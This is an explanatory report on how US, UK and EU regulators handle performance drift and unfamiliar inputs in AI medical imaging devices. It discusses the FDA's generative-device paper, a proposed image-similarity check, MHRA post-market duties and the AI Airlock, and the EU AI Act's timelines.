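On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Coleman (2026) quotes part of this request in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA named changes in clinical practice, patients, input data and healthcare infrastructure as possible causes of worse performance. It said users' behaviour and new clinical guidelines could also affect performance.

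A detector that examines images could flag only some of these changes. For instance, if a new guideline lowers the size at which doctors follow up a lung nodule, the scans will look the same, but a product that still applies the old limit will give outdated advice. Hospitals would need to check the product's rules against the new guideline.

### Why generative devices complicate scope

A typical chest X-ray classifier takes one kind of image and chooses from a fixed list of findings. A generative device might accept many kinds of images along with a typed question, then produce a free-text answer. Methods designed for a limited range of inputs may not suit such a device, because its validated scope is much harder to define.

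A device that accepts 20 types of scan and 10 types of question, and can discuss 50 findings, would have 10,000 possible combinations. A test with 5,000 cases, each covering one combination, would leave at least half of them untested. A detector that examined only the image would also miss some unfamiliar requests. For example, a user might submit an ordinary chest X-ray and ask about a shoulder injury, when the developers had tested only questions about the lungs.

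On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating generative devices. The FDA said in its announcement that these devices may introduce risks that other AI devices do not. The paper proposes no binding rules and is open for comment until 19 October 2026. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a law firm's summary of the paper, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions about matters such as risk, testing and monitoring.

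The FDA suggests assessing risk by what a device does and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Its proposed scale for what a device does runs from giving information that doesn't direct care to acting without supervision. Before sale, companies would test a device on standard sets of cases and then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device analyses real patients' data without affecting their care. This could show whether a hospital's scans and questions differ from those in the standard tests.

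The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It mentions repeating the standard tests, having clinicians review samples of a device's outputs and watching for deterioration. If the tests use the same cases each time, repeating them can show whether the device has changed, but not whether the hospital's patients or scanners have. Clinicians who review recent outputs could find problems caused by either kind of change.

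Lenz has found that the FDA is reluctant in practice to accept uncertainty in exchange for later monitoring. She also notes that the proposed controls after sale may require new legal powers.

Many generative devices will probably build on foundation models from other companies. The company selling the device may not have the foundation model's training data, so it may not be able to compare new images with that data for OOD detection. The discussion paper includes questions about master files for foundation models. Such files generally let a supplier give the FDA confidential information without sharing it with the company that uses its product. The FDA could then know more about the training data than the company that has to monitor the device.

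### A voluntary check of each patient's image

In May 2026, Kev Coleman of Paragon Health Institute, an American policy institute, proposed another approach, called Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA). Before an AI device analyses a patient's image, DSA would compare that image with the ones used to train and test the device. DSA is a form of OOD detection. Manufacturers and hospitals would use it voluntarily, and the proposal has no official status.

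Coleman wrote the paper partly because many authorised devices have limited clinical evidence. He cites Daniel Windecker's study of 903 devices, in which about half had reported clinical performance studies when they were authorised and a quarter were explicitly reported to have none. He also cites a study by Branden Lee and colleagues, which found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, and that devices without validation had more recalls per device.

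If DSA finds that an image is very different from the device's data, it alerts the physician, who has three options:

1. Don't use the device for this patient.
2. Use it, but require additional confirmation of its output.
3. Use it, but have less confidence in its output.

Coleman builds on a suggestion by Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu that hospitals use an AI system only for groups of patients in whom it works well. One of their examples is a breast cancer algorithm trained only on women, which hospitals could withhold from men. Coleman prefers to judge each image individually, because a man's image might resemble the training images closely enough for the device to work, while a woman's might be highly unusual.

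The similarity score would combine four measures:

- how similar the image is to the training images as a whole
- what share of the training images closely resemble it
- how similar it is to the test images as a whole
- how similar it is to the closest test image.

Coleman would give more weight to the test images, because the manufacturer used them to check the device's performance. He suggests building the score from existing methods of comparing images, without copying the device's own features. This would protect trade secrets and let one company sell the same tool for many devices. But a general tool might miss subtle differences that matter to a particular device.

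### The case against certification

An independent organisation could instead test and certify each device. Coleman argues that this would require large collections of images from many kinds of patients and scanners, and experts to establish the correct diagnoses. The cost could make certified devices too expensive for rural hospitals. A certificate would also describe the device only as it was when tested, and the software might later change. It would not show whether the device suits a particular patient.

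The last point is the strongest argument for DSA. A device could be right for 95% of patients in a certification test and still be unreliable for a patient whose scan looks nothing like the test images. DSA can avoid most of the expense of certification because it doesn't compare outputs with correct diagnoses, but that comparison is how certification measures accuracy. Hospitals could use DSA alongside independent testing to get evidence about both a device's accuracy and its reliability on unusual scans.

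Coleman expects DSA to be cheap because many hospitals would share the development costs, but nobody yet knows what it would cost to build and test. He also argues that it wouldn't need FDA approval because it checks whether a device is suitable rather than providing a medical function itself. This is questionable because DSA would analyse a patient's image and could lead a physician to reject a diagnostic device, and the exemption for decision-support software doesn't cover software intended to analyse medical images.

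### Would similarity predict accuracy?

DSA requires the manufacturer's training and test images. Under Coleman's proposal, the manufacturer could run the comparison itself, or a specialist company could run it in a private cloud. Hospitals would upload their patients' images, whereas the method by Wagner and colleagues keeps them at each site. Coleman expects manufacturers to offer DSA because it would reassure buyers. But frequent alerts would show buyers that a device doesn't suit many of their patients, which gives some manufacturers a reason not to offer it.

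Nobody has established what score should trigger an alert. Coleman acknowledges that this requires testing. The choice of comparison method will also matter. One method he suggests, the structural similarity index (SSIM), includes a comparison of brightness. Leaving out a small constant, the formula is:

brightness similarity = 2 × m₁ × m₂ / (m₁² + m₂²)

m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the same small area in two images. If a new scanner doubles the brightness everywhere, the similarity falls from 1 to 0.80, even if the patient's anatomy is identical. If a lesion makes 1% of the image 50% brighter, the similarity is about 0.92 in that area but 0.999 averaged over the whole image. A score that relied heavily on this measure would change a lot with a harmless shift in brightness and hardly at all with the lesion.

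Coleman considers it an advantage that DSA would detect differences between machines. But like other OOD detectors, it could raise alerts about harmless differences and miss population shifts, so hospitals would still need separate results for different patient groups.

Coleman acknowledges that a device won't necessarily fail on an unusual image. It can also fail on a familiar one. Suppose a device was right on 95% of its test images but on only 35 of the 50 most similar to a patient's image. DSA would classify the patient's image as familiar and raise no alert, even though the device was wrong on 30% of similar images. The manufacturer knows the correct diagnoses for its test images, so it could add this local error rate to the score.

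Coleman suggests trying DSA in the Veterans Health Administration, which serves more than 9.1 million veterans at 1,380 facilities. The trial would need to compare the device's error rates on flagged and unflagged images, not just count alerts. If the device were wrong on 10% of flagged images and 5% of the others, researchers would need about 430 of each, with confirmed diagnoses, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If DSA flagged one image in 20, they would have to screen about 8,600 images to find 430 flagged ones.

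## What do regulators in the United Kingdom and the European Union ask for?

Neither British nor EU law requires an imaging product to include an OOD detector. As in the United States, manufacturers choose how to monitor their products. But since June 2025, companies that sell devices in Great Britain have had stricter duties after the sale, and the EU's AI Act will add rules on robustness and human oversight.

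### Duties after sale in Great Britain

The British duties come from *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, says the government made the regulations on 16 December 2024 and they took effect on 16 June 2025. Products that a manufacturer had stopped supplying by then stay under the older rules, according to MHRA's *Introduction and scope*. Hospitals that make devices for their own use follow separate guidance.

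Manufacturers must analyse data on a product's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. They must also write a surveillance plan that includes:

- indicators and threshold values for reassessing the product's risks
- a statistical method for deciding when incidents have become significantly more frequent or severe
- ways of collecting complaints, users' experience and information about similar products.

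The share of images that a detector flags could be one of the indicators. For example, a manufacturer could promise to reassess the risks whenever a hospital's flag rate doubles for a week. The regulations let the manufacturer choose the indicators and thresholds.

An incident can be a wrong result from a diagnostic device that informs a decision about treatment, or a decline in performance when staff use the device as instructed. A flag alone isn't an incident, because the output may be right.

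Manufacturers must report each serious incident individually. An incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers usually have 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days for a public health threat. If a triage tool missed a brain haemorrhage and the patient died because treatment came too late, the manufacturer would have 10 days.

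Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents if it could seriously affect the balance of risks and benefits. In vitro diagnostics are products that examine samples taken from the body, and they generally include software for tissue slides. Their manufacturers must also report a significant increase in wrong results compared with the performance stated in the instructions.

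Trend reports depend on somebody noticing the errors. Suppose a product makes 20 errors a quarter, and a scanner update doubles that to 40. If hospitals reported every error, chance alone would produce a count that high in fewer than one quarter in 10,000. If they noticed and reported only one error in ten, the manufacturer would receive about four reports instead of two, and chance alone would produce four or more in one quarter out of seven. Drift monitoring could detect the effect of the update even if nobody had noticed a wrong output.

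If a manufacturer takes corrective action in another country for a model it also sells in Great Britain, but doesn't take the same action in Great Britain, the regulations require it to tell the government why. For instance, a company that withdrew its product from German hospitals after a scanner update but left it in use in British hospitals would have to explain its decision.

### What the AI Airlock tested

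The AI Airlock is an MHRA programme in which manufacturers and regulators use real products to investigate gaps in the rules. Its pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025, and four of the 40 applicants completed it. One was Newton's Tree with FAMOS, the platform that tested a learned OOD score on chest X-rays from Leeds and Glasgow.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) concludes that continuous monitoring can reveal risks earlier than periodic audits. It also describes a pattern of over-reliance on AI at one hospital site, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. In the interim analysis behind it, trainees in Glasgow agreed with the products more often over time, and FAMOS could not show whether that agreement was mistaken.

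The pilot did not settle how large a change should trigger action. MHRA held a workshop on this question in March 2025. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025) records the participants' views, which are not official policy. One suggestion was to investigate any deviation of 5% from a benchmark. Another was to set a lower threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. For example, a hospital whose detector normally flags 5% of images might start checking a sample of outputs at 7% and suspend the product at 15%.

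Participants thought hospitals should set such thresholds locally, because products and settings differ. Some warned that low thresholds could prompt manufacturers to update their models too often, and that frequent updates might make performance drift. The dashboard lacked demographic data, so it might not show a decline that affected only one group of patients.

The MHRA had received few incident reports about AI products. Participants suggested that the products might be working well, but also that staff might not know what to report or that problems might be hard to detect, so the low number is weak evidence of safety.

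Some workshop participants feared that reporting every wrong result would overwhelm the system. MHRA's account of the workshop describes all erroneous results from diagnostic devices as reportable incidents, but the 2024 regulations require individual reports only for serious incidents. Manufacturers can analyse other incidents together and report significant trends.

The MHRA expects manufacturers to consider the risks relevant to a product's intended purpose and address them in their risk management plans, but it does not specify how to monitor drift. The pilot report recommends that the agency consider further guidance on preventing harm, including who should monitor what.

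### What has followed in 2026

The Airlock's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. The phase included a workshop in February 2026 on surveillance and predetermined change control plans like those the FDA accepts. British law does not yet formally provide for such plans, although the MHRA supports their use.

One of the workshop's examples was DeepX AI's Dermosight, which helps pharmacies decide which skin lesions need urgent attention. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports concern that British collections contain too few images of dark skin to train such a product well. Participants wanted surveillance to measure performance separately for different groups, and some supported agreeing in advance how a manufacturer would retrain the product if a gap appeared.

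Another example was Eye2Gene, a research tool that uses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye diseases. A hospital may see few cases of these rare diseases, and the genetic tests that would confirm the tool's predictions can take a long time. Monitoring the scans for drift would not require waiting for the test results. Participants also pointed out that a fixed set of test images becomes less representative as hospitals introduce new imaging equipment. A detector that uses fixed reference images would have the same problem.

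The participants agreed that extending a product from adults to children would probably be a significant change requiring a new assessment. They also thought that surveillance should detect when hospitals use a product outside its intended purpose. This is the closest they came to calling for an OOD detector, although checking patients' recorded ages could detect some of this misuse.

MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (June 2026) described monitoring after sale as critical, because controlled tests cannot easily reproduce real use. MHRA's *AI Airlock* explains that the agency has since invited applications for a third phase of the AI Airlock programme, focused on surveillance. The programme's findings also inform a national commission that advises MHRA on regulating AI in healthcare.

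### Would a detector help to meet the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. It calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. For a hospital product, these are usually the manufacturer and the hospital. Four articles in the Act's 2024 text are especially relevant to unfamiliar images, but none requires an OOD detector.

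Under Article 13, the instructions for the hospital must describe the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data. A manufacturer could meet much of this duty by listing the scanners and patient groups on which it tested the product. A detector could help staff notice images that don't fit that list, but it can't replace the list.

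Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limitations, noticing anomalies and unexpected performance, and being free to disregard its output. A detector's flag could help a radiologist notice an unfamiliar image, but the manufacturer could also rely on user training and a clear display. The article also identifies automation bias as a risk, which a detector could worsen if doctors treated an unflagged image as safe.

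Article 15 provides the strongest argument for a detector. It requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve resilience. Recital 75, in the Act's introductory text, gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it encounters certain anomalies or operates outside predetermined boundaries.

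A detector that withholds the output for an unfamiliar image would fit this description well, and a simple rule that blocks scans from untested machines would fit it too. But recitals explain a law without creating duties.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Drift monitoring could help them decide which hospitals' diagnoses to sample and check first.

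### How the Act joins the device regulations

Medical devices in the EU have to meet the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) or, for tests on samples from the body, the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR). Independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. Software that informs diagnosis usually needs this assessment.

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is legally non-binding guidance on how these regulations and the AI Act work together. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of the guidance, most AI devices that need a notified body count as high-risk under the Act, but this doesn't change their risk class under the device regulations.

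Manufacturers can add the AI Act's requirements to their existing quality management, technical documents and surveillance, as long as they fully meet both the Act and the MDR. For example, a single surveillance plan could cover the incidents and complaints that the MDR requires manufacturers to track and the performance data that the AI Act requires.

### When the Act's duties begin

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. There are now two main dates:

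- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under certain EU safety laws.

Medical devices belong to the second group, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* confirms. Their previous date was 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The device regulations still apply, so manufacturers can't wait until 2028 to start monitoring their products.

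The duties may also change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision that would make the device regulations the main framework for AI in medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written after negotiators reached a provisional deal on the Omnibus in May 2026, still describes the revision as forthcoming. If lawmakers adopt it, the four articles might no longer apply directly to medical devices. Until then, manufacturers have to plan for August 2028.

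### Notified bodies and international principles

Notified bodies have their own list of questions for manufacturers of AI devices, Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). The article *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices - Notified Bodies' Point of View* points out that the list sets requirements for manufacturers' processes but not for their products. A notified body can therefore use the list to examine how a manufacturer decided which images its product should accept, but not to require an out-of-distribution detector. Team-NB (2024) left the specific requirements of the AI Act for a later revision.

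The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* in January 2025. The document's ten principles are practically identical to those the United States, Britain and Canada issued in 2021, according to Al-Faruque and Mezher's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025).

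The 2021 principles call for telling users the acceptable inputs and known limitations, and for monitoring products in use. They do not call for products to recognise unacceptable inputs themselves. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) builds on the principles and has chapters on human oversight, monitoring and labelling.

### Who must act on a flag?

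The hospital has to act first, because only its staff can withhold the output and arrange for someone to read the image. In England, mandatory national standards require healthcare organisations to manage the clinical risks of the software they use, but the MHRA notes that there are no specific powers to enforce the standards.

Article 26 of the AI Act gives hospitals more explicit duties. They must use a high-risk system according to its instructions and monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's intended purpose. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed creates a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.

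Longer-term responsibility depends on what caused the flag. The Danish Medicines Agency's *FAQ on AI in medical devices* explains that the manufacturer is responsible for a malfunction when staff follow its instructions, but in principle not when they disregard them. If a detector flags a child's scan that the hospital sent to an adult-only product, the hospital needs to correct its routing rule. If the detector flags scans from a supported machine after a software update, the manufacturer needs to investigate.

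British manufacturers have similar duties. A manufacturer that identifies a risk that compromises a product's safety or performance must act as soon as possible. However, it may never learn about the flags. At the 2025 workshop, manufacturers and hospitals each complained that the other didn't engage enough after installation.

A platform supplier such as Newton's Tree may be the first to see a wider problem, because it can view performance data for every product and site on its platform. But the 2024 regulations place the surveillance duties on the device's manufacturer, not on a company that only monitors the device. MDR Regulator's *Digital platforms and AI-driven medical software* describes separate EU guidance for platforms that host medical software, so a supplier's duties in the EU may depend on whether it also distributes the products.

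A hospital can settle much of this in its contracts, for example by requiring the platform supplier to send each flag to the radiology department immediately and a daily count of flags for each scanner model to the manufacturer. Without such a requirement, if flags rose at five hospitals after the same scanner update, each hospital might mistake the problem for a local fault, and the platform supplier might have no legal duty to tell them about the others.
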